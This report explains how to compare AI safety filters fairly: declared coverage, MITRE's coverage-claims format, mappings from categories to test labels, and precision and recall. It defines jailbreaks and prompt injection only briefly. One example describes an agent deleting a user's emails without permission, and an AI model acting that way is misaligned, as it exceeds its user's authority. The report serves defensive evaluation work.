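# Scoring AI safety filters only on the threats they claim to cover

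## Why safety filters are hard to compare

A safety filter is a classifier that screens an AI system's inputs and outputs and flags harmful material. A developer can add or replace one without retraining the model it protects. Some filters cover a long list of harms, from hate speech to false information about voting, and others look for a single type of attack. Anyone who compares two filters has to decide whether to mark one down for missing a threat that its maker never said it would catch. One answer is to let each maker declare what its filter covers and to score the filter on those threats alone, but this gives the maker some control over the result.

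In this report, a threat class is one kind of harmful content or attack, such as self-harm content. A taxonomy is a list of threat classes with their definitions.

### Where filters sit

Jailbreaks are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys filters designed to stop them and sorts the filters by when they act. A filter can check the user's prompt before the model reads it, the model's internal signals while it generates an answer, or the finished answer before the user sees it. When the filter blocks something, the user gets a stock refusal.

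Safety filters have more places to check in agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools such as email or search. Microsoft's *guardrails overview* for its Foundry cloud platform lists four: the user's input, the agent's proposed call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview, work only for agents, and have to be switched on by the operator. In Microsoft's example, an operator turns on violence detection for an agent's input and output but not for its tools, so violent content in the tool calls is not scanned.

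The main kinds of filter are content moderation services, guard models and prompt-injection detectors. Companies host moderation services, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI's moderation service, and customers send them text or images to check. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, are language models fine-tuned to classify prompts and responses. Developers can usually download guard models and run them themselves.

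Prompt-injection detectors look for attacks on the model's instructions, whatever the topic. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page describes a prompt injection as input that uses untrusted text from users or third parties to make a model carry out unintended instructions. Meta's detector looks for both injections and jailbreaks, and its only outputs are "benign" and "malicious". According to Mozilla.ai's page *Prompt Guard 2*, it reads prompts and is not meant for judging responses. Mozilla.ai's wider catalogue, *Guardrails*, also has groups for filters that find personal data, invented facts or off-topic text. These groups overlap, and some filters listed under content safety also detect jailbreaks.

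### What current filters cover

Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma lists four harm types: sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. Microsoft's *content filter severity levels* page also lists four for Azure: hate, sexual, violence and self-harm. The two companies divide harms differently. Google puts instructions for suicide under dangerous content, along with firearms and the promotion of terrorism, while Microsoft has a separate category for self-harm. Google treats harassment as a separate harm, but Microsoft puts it under hate and lists bullying under hate, violence and self-harm.

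Azure's four categories are also only part of the product. Microsoft's overview lists twelve risks, including attacks in the user's prompt, indirect attacks and the reproduction of protected text or code. Whether Azure covers prompt injection therefore depends on which controls a tester turns on. Operators can also set the service to flag everything from mild material upwards or only the most severe.

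Llama Guard 3 has a longer list of hazards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, names thirteen, including defamation, elections, intellectual property and privacy, and adds a category for code interpreter abuse. Mozilla.ai's current page *Llama Guard* also lists fourteen categories. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), Meta's paper on a compressed version, cautions that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge to judge, and recommends more complex systems where those hazards matter most.

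The table sets these filters side by side on some of the threats where they differ.

| Threat | ShieldGemma | Azure's four harm categories | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harassment | Yes | Within hate | No category of its own | No |
| Suicide and self-harm | Within dangerous content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defamation | No | No | Yes | No |
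| False election information | No | No | Yes | No |
| Prompt injection | No | No (Azure has separate controls) | No | Yes |

Even these entries hold only for particular versions, so a comparison that names only the brand doesn't tell readers what the filter covers. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) describes a model for conversations about images that covers thirteen categories and leaves out the one for code interpreters. The image model in the ShieldGemma Team's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) covers sexually explicit material, violence and gore, and dangerous content, but not hate or harassment, which the text model covers.

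The number of categories a filter lists is not, by itself, a good measure of what it covers. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* page lists 23, near the top of the current range. OpenAI's service has 13, according to Mozilla.ai's page *OpenAI Moderation*, but these are subdivisions of six broader harms, so "hate" and "hate/threatening" count as two. None of the 13 is for prompt injection. Some filters have no fixed list. The guard model in *Shieldstral* (2026) answers a yes/no question that the operator writes, so its coverage depends on that question. The reasoning is that content suited to a cybersecurity tool could do serious harm on a mental health platform.

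Agents have widened the gaps in what safety filters cover. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deletes a user's emails without permission. This breaks the rules for agents but may not fit any conventional definition of harmful content or a cyberattack. The guard models in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) have the same gap, since none of their content categories describes an assistant that obeys an instruction its user never gave.

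### Counting hits and false alarms

Nearly all published scores for filters come from four counts. Suppose a test has 100 harmful items and 900 harmless ones, and a filter produces these results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless items | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

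Precision and F1 depend on how many harmless items the tester includes. With 9,900 harmless items instead of 900, the same filter would raise 495 false alarms, and its precision would drop to 14% even though its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same. Real use is normally like this, because most prompts are harmless. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, ran several filters on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users. The larger of the two Llama Guard 3 models they tried had a false-alarm rate of 9.3%, which was enough to make more than 86% of its flags wrong.

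A test needs harmless items, because without them a filter that flagged everything would get full marks. Ranking filters by recall alone has the same problem even when harmless items are included, because recall counts only the share of harmful items caught. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) ranked 14 filters by recall on 79,331 items, of which 54.7% were harmful. A filter that flagged every item would have ranked first, and its F1 of 0.71 would have been better than that of eight of the 14 filters. The top-ranked filter, a version of Qwen3Guard, caught 84% of the harmful items, but the published counts imply that it also flagged 46% of the harmless ones.

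That 46% does not predict results in ordinary use, because all the harmless items came from one collection of web text and many were borderline. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as harmless if its automatic toxicity score was 0.5 or lower, and their figures imply that about four in five of these texts scored above 0.3.

The choice of harmless test items can affect a filter's ranking as much as the choice of harmful ones. *InjecGuard* (2024) showed that two well-known injection detectors treated a harmless sentence as an attack because it contained the word "ignore". The paper introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that are common in injection attacks. Newer guard models still raise false alarms on it. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false-alarm rate of IBM's Granite guard model rose from 1.8% on prompts with one such word to 10.6% on prompts with three,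 while Llama Guard 4's rose from zero to 2.7%. Mozilla.ai found a similar spread for Llama Guard 3 on two general sets of harmless prompts, with false-alarm rates of 2.8% and 12.6%.

### The dilemma

Recall on a mixed test is an average over threat classes, so it does not show which classes a filter missed. Harsh and colleagues used eight classes: violence, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. ShieldGemma caught 45% of the harmful items overall and came eleventh. It scored low partly because it is specialised. It caught 14% of the profanity, which is not on Google's list of the harms it covers. But it also caught only 17% of the harassment, which is on the list. The overall rank combines both kinds of miss, and a reader cannot separate them without the results for each class.

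MetaHateBERT, a hate speech detector, came last with a recall of 16%. Harsh and colleagues cite this as evidence that general-purpose filters do better than specialised ones, but the overall figure is weak evidence because most of the test didn't involve hate speech. The result for hate speech alone is better evidence, since MetaHateBERT caught 20% of it and the Qwen model caught 89%.

The penalty matters because operators can combine specialized filters. Mo and colleagues trained five small filters, each for one group of threats, and a router that sends every conversation to the relevant ones. Averaged over 15 threat classes, the largest version of the system reached an F1 of 0.710 at naming the right class, slightly above the 0.705 of the best single model trained on the same data. Yet any one of its five filters would score very poorly on a test of all 15 classes.

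Testing each filter on its maker's own claims removes the penalty but creates a different problem. Wróbel and colleagues ran a similar test, in which annotators counted a flag as correct if it fit that filter's own definitions. Bielik Guard, the team's own product, covers five categories and leaves out disinformation, jailbreaks and copyright. The smaller of its two current models had a precision of 78%, against 14% for the larger Llama Guard 3 model.

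The comparison is informative about false alarms but contains no recall figures, because the annotators looked only at prompts that at least one filter had flagged. Bielik Guard was therefore not penalized for its narrow list of categories. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in precision reflects differences in the task as well as in quality. The test also scored Llama Guard 3 on its declared categories but outside its declared languages, since Polish is not among the eight that Mozilla.ai lists for it. Language cannot explain the whole gap, though, because Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and the version tested had a precision of only 11%.

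A filter's recall can vary widely depending on which classes it is scored on. The 14 filters in the study by Harsh and colleagues caught 78% of self-harm content on average but only 43% of threats. One of these filters, MD-Judge, had a recall of 71% over all eight classes but about 99% on violence and on self-harm. If its maker claimed to cover only those two classes, its recall score would rise by about 28 points without any change to the filter.

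Testing every filter on every threat penalises specialists, while testing each filter only on the threats its maker says it covers lets the maker choose the test. A filter's declared scope is the set of threat classes its maker says it covers. A full-set score ignores declared scope and counts every threat class in the test. An own-scope score counts only the classes in that filter's declared scope. A common-scope score counts only the classes that fall within the declared scope of every filter being compared. Some pairs, such as ShieldGemma and Prompt Guard 2, have no such classes.

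## How a filter's scope is declared

Own-scope and common-scope scores both require a record of what each maker claims its filter covers. The most detailed format for this record comes from software security, where vendors sell tools that scan programs for flaws. Scoring these tools raises the same problem as scoring safety filters, because some look for many kinds of flaw and others search thoroughly for a few.

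### MITRE's format for coverage claims

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public, numbered list of the kinds of flaw that can make software or hardware vulnerable. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs it, drafted a standard way for vendors to state which of these weaknesses their tools can find. MITRE's *Coverage Claims Representation (CCR)* (2011) gives version 0.3 of the draft. MITRE worried that buyers would reject a tool that analysed a few weaknesses deeply, just because it missed the rest of the list. With a claims file for each tool, testers could compare tools that claim the same weaknesses "without penalizing tools that do not make claims for those weaknesses".

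The file opens with the vendor, the tool's name and version, the date of the claim and the version of the CWE list. It also gives the programming language and whether the tool reads source code or compiled programs. It then lists each weakness with its number, name and "match accuracy", which describes how closely the tool's detection rules fit the CWE entry. The vendor can also add comments and the names of those rules.

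Match accuracy has nine possible values. The right-hand column of this table gives an invented parallel for a safety filter.

| Value | Meaning | Parallel for a safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The rules and the CWE entry cover the same weakness | The filter and the shared list define self-harm in the same way |
| CWE-more-abstract | The entry is broader than the rules, and no closer entry exists | The filter detects bomb-making instructions, but the list has only "weapons" |
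| CWE-more-specific | The entry is narrower than the rules, but the broader entries above it do not fit | The filter detects all abusive language, but the nearest entry is "threats" |
| CWE-partial | The entry and the rules overlap only in part, and no closer entry exists | The filter's "harassment" overlaps with the list's "bullying" |
| Not-covered | No rule finds this weakness | The maker states that the filter does not detect prompt injection |
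| No-CWE-available | The rules find a weakness that the vendor thinks the list should include | The filter detects agents that delete files without permission, and the list has no such class |
| Not-CWE-applicable | The rules are not about a weakness, but about coding style, for example | The filter detects off-topic questions |
| Unknown | The author of the claim does not know how well the two match, usually because the author is an outsider | A rival or tester fills in the form |
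| No-claim | The author makes no claim about this weakness | The maker does not mention defamation |

Any weakness the file leaves out counts as "No-claim", so a vendor only has to write entries for the weaknesses it wants to claim. MITRE included "Not-covered" as an option so that vendors could explain a gap. A buyer who sees "Not-covered" knows to look for another tool for that weakness, but can't tell from "No-claim" whether the tool would find it. The two are equivalent for an own-scope score, since neither is a claim.

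MITRE also published a sample file, compiled from information that two vendors, Klocwork and Coverity, had put online. The Klocwork part marks three weaknesses as "Not-covered" and gives a reason for each. One, for example, occurs only in PHP code, which Klocwork did not analyse. The sample also shows how hard it is for an outsider to fill in the form. Question marks stand in for both tools' version numbers, and one Coverity rule for integer overflow is listed as an "Exact" match for division by zero, a different flaw. A claim can also go out of date without any change to the tool. Another Coverity rule, for infinite loops, is marked "No-CWE-available", but according to a comment beside it, version 1.12 of the list added an entry for that flaw.

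MITRE stressed the word "claim" because neither the format nor its wider compatibility programme checked whether a tool could find what its vendor listed. The programme let vendors advertise their products as "CWE-compatible", and *Requirements and Recommendations for CWE Compatibility and CWE Effectiveness* (Martin and Christey, 2011) set out its draft rules. Vendors had to publish a list of the weaknesses their products covered, preferably in the new format. Reviewers would check that each of a tool's rules pointed to the right CWE entry. For detection, vendors had to warrant only that a tool was sometimes right when it reported a weakness, and that it sometimes reported a weakness that was there.

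Martin and Christey set out a second status, "CWE-effective", with a formal procedure for testing a tool only on the weaknesses its vendor declared. The vendor would list those weaknesses, request test files for them alone, run its tool on the files and agree to let MITRE publish the results.

The format was still a proposal when Richard Struse of the US Department of Homeland Security presented it at a conference that October. His slides, *CWE Coverage Claims Representation (CCR)* (2011), count 682 weaknesses on the CWE list and 49 products and services whose makers had declared them compatible. They also list the specificity of claims and the use of disclaimers among the open issues. MITRE's *Requirements and Recommendations for CWE Compatibility* (2023) still made vendors publish a list of the weaknesses they covered, but no longer included the claims format or the effectiveness tests.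 The programme ended on 16 April 2024, according to the notice on MITRE's *CWE Compatibility* page. MITRE archived the product listings and now leaves vendors to follow the requirements on their own.

### How makers describe AI filters

Makers of AI filters describe scope more loosely, in model cards (the information pages that developers publish with a model), service documentation and research papers. They have no shared list like CWE, so each maker names and defines its own classes.

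A category's definition can matter more than its name. *Llama Guard*, Meta's 2023 paper on the first version of its guard model, briefly defines six categories. Under "Suicide & Self Harm", if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that does not link to health resources counts as a violation, even if it is supportive. Another maker could use the same category name and treat that reply as harmless. "Criminal Planning" covers only crimes that fit none of the other five categories, so its scope depends on theirs. Differences like these make it hard to match declared classes to the labels in a test set.

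The paper also gives limits that a list of categories would omit. Meta's team fine-tuned the model only in English and does not guarantee its performance in other languages. The team also does not claim that the model covers its own policy perfectly.

Service documentation can make a filter's scope depend on the model and the customer. Anthropic's support page on its cybersecurity safeguards applies only to Claude models in the Opus and Sonnet classes. It lists two kinds of blocked activity: activity that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that also has defensive uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Customers can apply through a verification programme for looser safeguards on the second kind, but not the first. A tester with a verified account might therefore be testing a filter with a narrower scope than most customers have.

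A plain list of categories also has no rule for interpreting omissions. If a maker lists four harms but not prompt injection, readers cannot tell whether the maker left it out on purpose, tried to cover it and failed, or never considered it.

### When a competitor fills in the form

Some papers on new filters include a table of what rival filters can do. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, compares its guard model with five others, using ticks and crosses. The table's five rows are safety risks, jailbreaks, jailbreaks of agents, permissive licensing and the ability to explain decisions. AprielGuard is the only filter with a tick in every row.

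The row for safety risks has a tick for all six filters, which hides most of the differences in their scope. ShieldGemma gets a tick for four harm types, and AprielGuard gets the same tick for a taxonomy of 16. The table also has only one column for Llama Guard, although the team tested three versions. MITRE's format would have tied each claim to a version and let the team mark entries it was unsure about as "Unknown".

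The team did not use the table to decide which filters to test on which threats. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard have crosses for jailbreaks, but the team still scored them on a collection of jailbreaks and prompt injections. ShieldGemma caught 24% of the attacks and the three versions of Llama Guard caught between 23% and 48%, compared with 92% for AprielGuard. The team also ran Meta's attack detector, Prompt Guard 2, on ordinary harmful content, and it caught 2%. Prompt Guard 2 and two other tested filters are missing from the table, while the team did not test MD-Judge and WildGuard, which are in it.

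The team explained that filters and test sets define their categories in incompatible ways, so it compared filters only on whether they detected safety risks in general and attacks in general. This avoids arguments about individual categories, but it means each filter is scored on the full set regardless of any cross in the table. The table describes the market, but a reader who wants to know whether a low score means a filter falls short of its maker's claims has to check the maker's own documents.

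### Scope set when the filter runs

Like the guard model in *Shieldstral*, the original Llama Guard takes its list of categories from its prompt each time it runs, so it has no fixed scope to look up. The prompt contains numbered categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the assistant's. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated categories.

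Meta's team altered the training examples in two ways to teach the model to judge only by the categories in the prompt. In some examples, it removed a random number of categories that the conversation did not violate and kept the label. In others, it removed every category that the conversation did violate and changed the label to "safe". In one of the paper's examples, an assistant tells a user to get a tiger by stealing one from a zoo. The correct answer is "unsafe" if criminal planning is on the list and "safe" if that category is removed. The team also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them.

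Meta's results suggest that declaring a filter's scope in its instructions worked well for familiar categories. Meta gave Llama Guard one category at a time and counted all other prompts as negative, including harmful ones from other categories. It measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.798 on guns and illegal weapons. Only 166 of the 6,769 harmful prompts in Meta's full dataset belonged to that category, so a filter that recognised every harmful prompt but ignored the category in its instructions would score about 0.02.

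The evidence on unfamiliar categories is weaker. On a test set built around OpenAI's categories, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own list, 0.847 with OpenAI's list, and 0.872 when the prompt also contained descriptions and a few examples. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856. These scores depend only on whether the filter recognised harmful prompts as harmful, so they do not show that it kept to the new list. Llama Guard scored lower on individual OpenAI categories, partly because it was trained with hate and violence as a single category.

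When a filter takes its policy from the prompt, the evaluator can set the scope instead of the maker. If an evaluator leaves self-harm out of the prompt and then counts missed self-harm items as errors, the score penalizes the filter for following its instructions. If the evaluator pastes in the test's whole taxonomy, every item falls in scope, and the own-scope score equals the full-set score. The prompt's wording can also affect the score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default policy, so the AprielGuard paper tested it with AprielGuard's taxonomy and a policy prompt written by the AprielGuard team. It caught 44% of the attacks with this competitor's prompt, but OpenAI might have written a better one. A published score for such a filter should include the full text of the prompt.

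Settings can also change what a filter with fixed categories covers, as Azure's severity levels do. Qwen3Guard sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, and leaves the user to decide how to treat the middle group. When the AprielGuard team counted controversial content as unsafe, Qwen3Guard caught 94% of safety risks and had a false-alarm rate of 18%. When the team counted it as safe, the figures were 87% and 9%.

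### A filter that is narrow by design

A filter's declared scope can depend heavily on what it excludes. In 2025, Anthropic deployed classifiers with Claude Opus 4 to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company was concerned with help across a whole weapons project, beyond what people could already do without a language model. It said the safeguards did not aim to address other topics, jailbreaks that work only in particular cases, or single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula for sarin, although the safeguards might block such facts incidentally. A test set could easily label a question about that formula "chemical weapons", but letting the question through would not contradict Anthropic's claim.

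*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked because it did not yet have a more precise classifier. Blocked requests go to a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define the classifier's scope and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. The new version still blocks work that could serve either medicine or weapons, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, as well as a margin of requests that are very likely harmless. Tests of Fable 5 from before and after the update therefore cover different scopes, even though the model's name is the same.

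Later releases have kept the narrow focus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, states that the model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. It describes one of the threats behind them as a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 for general use, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Approved organisations can apply to use the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2.

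These classifiers cover only part of what Anthropic's Usage Policy, its general rules for users, addresses, and they also block some requests the policy permits. Their scope therefore should not be inferred from the policy. Anthropic cautions that a blocked request does not by itself mean that the user broke the policy.

### A sample declaration

The declaration below adapts MITRE's fields to an imaginary filter called Harbour. It adds definitions, exclusions and settings because these often determine whether a test item is in scope.

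| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Maker and author of the declaration | Example Labs |
| Filter and version | Harbour 2.1 |
| Date of declaration | 1 December 2026 |
| Taxonomy | Example Labs threat list, version 3 |
| Input type | Text only: user prompts and model responses, but not tool calls or tool responses |
| Languages | English and Spanish |
| Settings | Default threshold, with the maker's standard prompt (published in full) |
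| Threat classes not listed | No claim |

| Threat class | Definition | Claim | Exclusions or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Text that encourages suicide or self-injury, or explains how to do it | Covered | Excludes people describing their own distress, and prevention material |
| Hate speech | Text that demeans people or calls for harm to them because of race, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation | Covered | Excludes quotation in news reports or teaching |
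| Weapons | Usable instructions for making weapons | Partly covered: firearms and explosives only | Excludes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and general facts about how weapons work |
| Prompt injection | Untrusted text that tries to make a model follow instructions its user did not give | Not covered | Harbour does not read tool responses, where many of these attacks arrive |

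If Harbour misses a Spanish request for pipe bomb instructions, the miss counts against its own-scope score. The same request in French is out of scope, and so is an English request for nerve agent instructions. Defamation is also out of scope because the declaration does not mention it.

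## Matching declared threats to test labels

Harbour's declaration lists what the filter covers, but a test set has its own labels. To score Harbour on its declared scope, someone must first decide which labels match which entries in the declaration. Researchers call this step mapping. Several mappings are often defensible, and they can lead to different scores.

### Why matching names is not enough

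Many filters and test sets have a category for self-harm, but they define it differently. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines OpenAI's category as text that supports self-harm or describes it graphically. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) includes eating disorders and dangerous online challenges under self-harm but leaves out text that only describes it. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that builds tests for AI. A graphic account of a suicide that doesn't encourage self-harm therefore falls inside OpenAI's category but outside MLCommons'.

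Harbour's entry covers text that encourages suicide or self-injury or explains how to do either. A test item labelled "self-harm" might ask for help hiding an eating disorder. One mapper could treat this as self-injury and include it, while another could leave it out.

A filter's category can also overlap with more than one test category. Under the MLCommons rules, instructions for making a chemical weapon belong to "indiscriminate weapons", but encouragement to use one belongs to "violent crimes". The first version of Llama Guard covered both kinds of content in a single category for guns and illegal weapons. Matching the two weapons categories by name would leave out items that encourage the use of chemical weapons, which Llama Guard's maker claimed to catch.

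Some filters use a different kind of category. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hate speech, which discriminates against a group, from toxicity, which includes any rude or disrespectful comment. Most toxic comments are not hate speech. Some hate speech relies on stereotypes or irony rather than slurs and insults, so a filter built to find rude comments could easily miss it. Whether such hate speech falls within a toxicity filter's scope depends on how literally the person matching threats to labels reads "toxicity".

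A shared taxonomy would remove much of this work. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, adopts the MLCommons list for that reason, but notes that many organisations still use their own definitions.

### Aligning categories one at a time

Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation model with Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for qualities such as toxicity and insult. They paired each OpenAI category with the closest Perspective score, or with the highest of several scores when no single score matched.

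| OpenAI category | Perspective score used |
|---|---|
| Hate | Identity attack |
| Violence | Threat |
| Sexual | Highest of sexually explicit, profanity and flirtation |
| Harassment | Highest of toxicity, severe toxicity, insult and threat |
| Self-harm | None |

They starred results based on an approximate match and gave Perspective no score where they found no match. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, as Meta's team later did for Llama Guard.

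Which model scored higher depended heavily on whose labels the test used. On text labelled with OpenAI's taxonomy, OpenAI's model scored higher in all four categories that had a match. On Jigsaw's own dataset, Perspective scored higher on four of the five labels. The reversal was clearest where OpenAI's "violence" label was paired with Jigsaw's "threat" label. OpenAI's model led by 0.737 to 0.520 on "violence", and Perspective led by 0.749 to 0.614 on "threat". Markov and colleagues were not surprised, and took the result as evidence that a filter's training taxonomy should match its intended use.

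The results on two outside collections of hate speech are more informative about quality, because both services had a category for attacks on groups and OpenAI had not trained on either collection. OpenAI's model scored higher on both, with 0.647 against 0.596 on one and 0.905 against 0.875 on the other.

The published mapping also reflects many small decisions. Because the "sexual" score included profanity, a comment with a swear word but no sexual content could get a high "sexual" score. This might have helped or hurt Perspective, but the team scored only one version of the mapping, so the results can't show which. The stars were also inconsistent. According to the appendix, Perspective's "threat" leaves out graphic violence and so is not a perfect match for OpenAI's "violence", but only the result on Jigsaw's data has a star for this pairing.

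### Llama Guard's three methods

In *Llama Guard*, Meta's team rejected pairing a filter's categories with test labels. The team argued that some categories have no counterpart and that others have unclear ones, which leaves the mapper to make subjective choices. Even if the two lists matched perfectly, they could set different thresholds for what is allowed. The team instead used three other methods, each of which treats items outside a filter's scope differently.

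For example, suppose a user asks how to buy a gun without a background check. A toxicity filter might score the request 0.05 for toxicity, 0.02 for insult and 0.15 for threat (these figures are invented).

**The highest score in any category.** This method asks only whether a filter treats an item as harmful. If a filter has n categories and sₖ(x) is its score for item x in category k, the overall score is

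s(x) = max(s₁(x), s₂(x), …, sₙ(x))

The gun request gets a score of 0.15, the highest of its three category scores. The test counts the request as harmful, so each harmless prompt that scores higher lowers the filter's result. The method uses the highest score regardless of which category produced it. If the user had added an insult, the toxicity score might have risen to 0.90, and the filter would have received credit for catching a weapons request when it had detected only the insult.

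Microsoft's Azure service returned a severity level from 0 to 6 for each category instead of a probability, so Meta's team took the highest level across categories, tried each cut-off from 1 to 6 and kept the one that worked best on each dataset. Tuning the cut-off on the test data favoured Azure.

Meta's team tested Llama Guard on each category by counting that category as positive and everything else as negative. In the weapons test, hate speech counts as negative along with the harmless prompts, so the tester has to tell the filter to look only for weapons. Llama Guard can follow that instruction. A toxicity filter with fixed outputs can't, so it would probably score hateful prompts well above the gun request, and each of them would count as a false alarm. In the hate speech test, the gun request counts as negative, so the toxicity filter is correct to give it a low score.

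**One class against harmless items only.** The weapons test now drops hate speech and every other harmful class, so the gun request has to outscore only the harmless prompts. The hate speech test leaves out the gun request. Meta's team used this method for rival services because it saw no straightforward way to decide which of those services' fixed scores stood for weapons.

The team warned that this last method can overstate a filter's performance because it removes hard negatives, which are items that resemble the target class but don't belong to it. In a weapons test, a request for help planning an armed robbery is a hard negative. A filter that recognises harm in general but cannot tell a robbery from a gun sale will wrongly flag that request, and the tester will miss the error if the request has been removed.

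The choice of negatives can change a filter's score greatly. If a filter recognised all harm but ignored which class it belonged to, its score on Meta's weapons test would rise from about 0.02 to a perfect 1 if harmless prompts were the only negatives.

### Weak filters or foreign taxonomies?

Meta published results for each category in December 2023. All three filters have changed since then, so the figures are useful mainly as an example of how to read such a comparison. Llama Guard was tested on separating each category's prompts from all other items, while the rival services were tested on separating them from harmless items only. The last column, calculated from Meta's count of prompts in each category, gives the score for random guessing on the rivals' test.

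| Category (prompts) | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | Perspective | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.857 | 0.666 | 0.578 | 0.195 |
| Sexual content | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.243 | 0.038 |
| Criminal planning | 0.927 | 0.596 | 0.534 | 0.351 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.798 | 0.035 | 0.054 | 0.022 |
| Regulated substances | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.110 | 0.073 |
| Self-harm | 0.842 | 0.417 | 0.107 | 0.012 |

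On weapons, OpenAI's service scored 0.035 and Llama Guard scored 0.798. The rivals took the more lenient kind of test, so the missing hard negatives cannot explain the gap. The best explanation is that OpenAI's service wasn't built to detect weapons requests. Its eleven categories at the time covered hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and its scores on weapons and drugs were barely better than guessing, whereas even a weak weapons detector should do noticeably better. These two rows show that a customer who needed to block weapons requests should not have relied on OpenAI's service, but they give almost no evidence of how well it did the job OpenAI had described.

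The self-harm row is different because OpenAI did claim to cover self-harm. OpenAI's service scored 0.417, far above guessing but about half of Llama Guard's score. The gap may partly reflect real weakness, but it may also come partly from the definitions, since Meta counted requests for information on self-harm methods, while OpenAI's published definition mentions only support and graphic description. The same uncertainty applies to sexual content, where OpenAI's service scored 0.231 on Meta's data. OpenAI's model had scored 0.970 on OpenAI's own labels a year earlier, although the two datasets differ too much for a direct comparison.

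Llama Guard also had an advantage because Meta's in-house team labelled one pool of data, trained the model on three quarters of it and tested all three filters on the rest. On that whole test set, using each example's highest score in any category, Llama Guard led OpenAI's service by 0.945 to 0.764. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that none of the three had trained on, it led by only 0.626 to 0.588. Most of its advantage on Meta's data therefore probably came from training on Meta's taxonomy and style of prompts.

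A mapping has to name the version of each filter, because coverage changes. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) maps eleven filters to the six categories of RabakBench, its test for languages used in Singapore. The mapping includes newer "illicit" categories in OpenAI's service that were not among the eleven categories in Meta's comparison. Reusing a mapping from 2023 would leave them out.

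### Mapping three filters to X-Sensitive

The mapper can also keep only the filter's categories that seem to fit the test. Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* with X-Sensitive, a set of 8,000 posts from the social network X labelled for conflictual language, profanity, sexually explicit material, drugs, self-harm and spam. They reported using 5 of Llama Guard 2's 11 categories, 15 of the 18 in OpenAI's service and 12 of Perspective's 16.

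The mapping in the paper's appendix gives different counts. Only 11 of OpenAI's 18 categories are distinct, because the list repeats seven with different punctuation, such as "self_harm" and "self-harm". The team used nine of the 11 and left out the two for violence. For Perspective, the appendix maps only four of the 16 scores and leaves out the other 12. Readers can find these discrepancies only because the team published the full mapping.

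The choice of matches probably affected the results for conflictual language, where Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 16.1 out of 100, against 63.1 for OpenAI's service and 64.0 for Perspective. X-Sensitive's label covers hate speech and any other attack on a person. The team matched it to Llama Guard 2's "hate" category, which follows the MLCommons taxonomy and covers attacks based on protected characteristics such as race or religion. The taxonomy explicitly excludes attacks based on a person's profession or politics. For OpenAI's service, the team counted the harassment categories as well as the hate categories, and for Perspective it used the general toxicity score.

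Llama Guard 2 lost marks for missing insults that its hate speech category did not include. It may also have been poor at finding hate speech in social media posts. A score on hate speech alone would help to separate the two explanations. The annotators had labelled hate speech separately, but they disagreed so often about its boundaries that the team merged it with other attacks.

The filters' scores were much closer to each other where their categories matched the labels better. On sexually explicit posts, Llama Guard 2 scored 75.5, OpenAI's service 73.0 and Perspective 81.0. On self-harm, Llama Guard 2 scored 43.6 and OpenAI's service 46.3.

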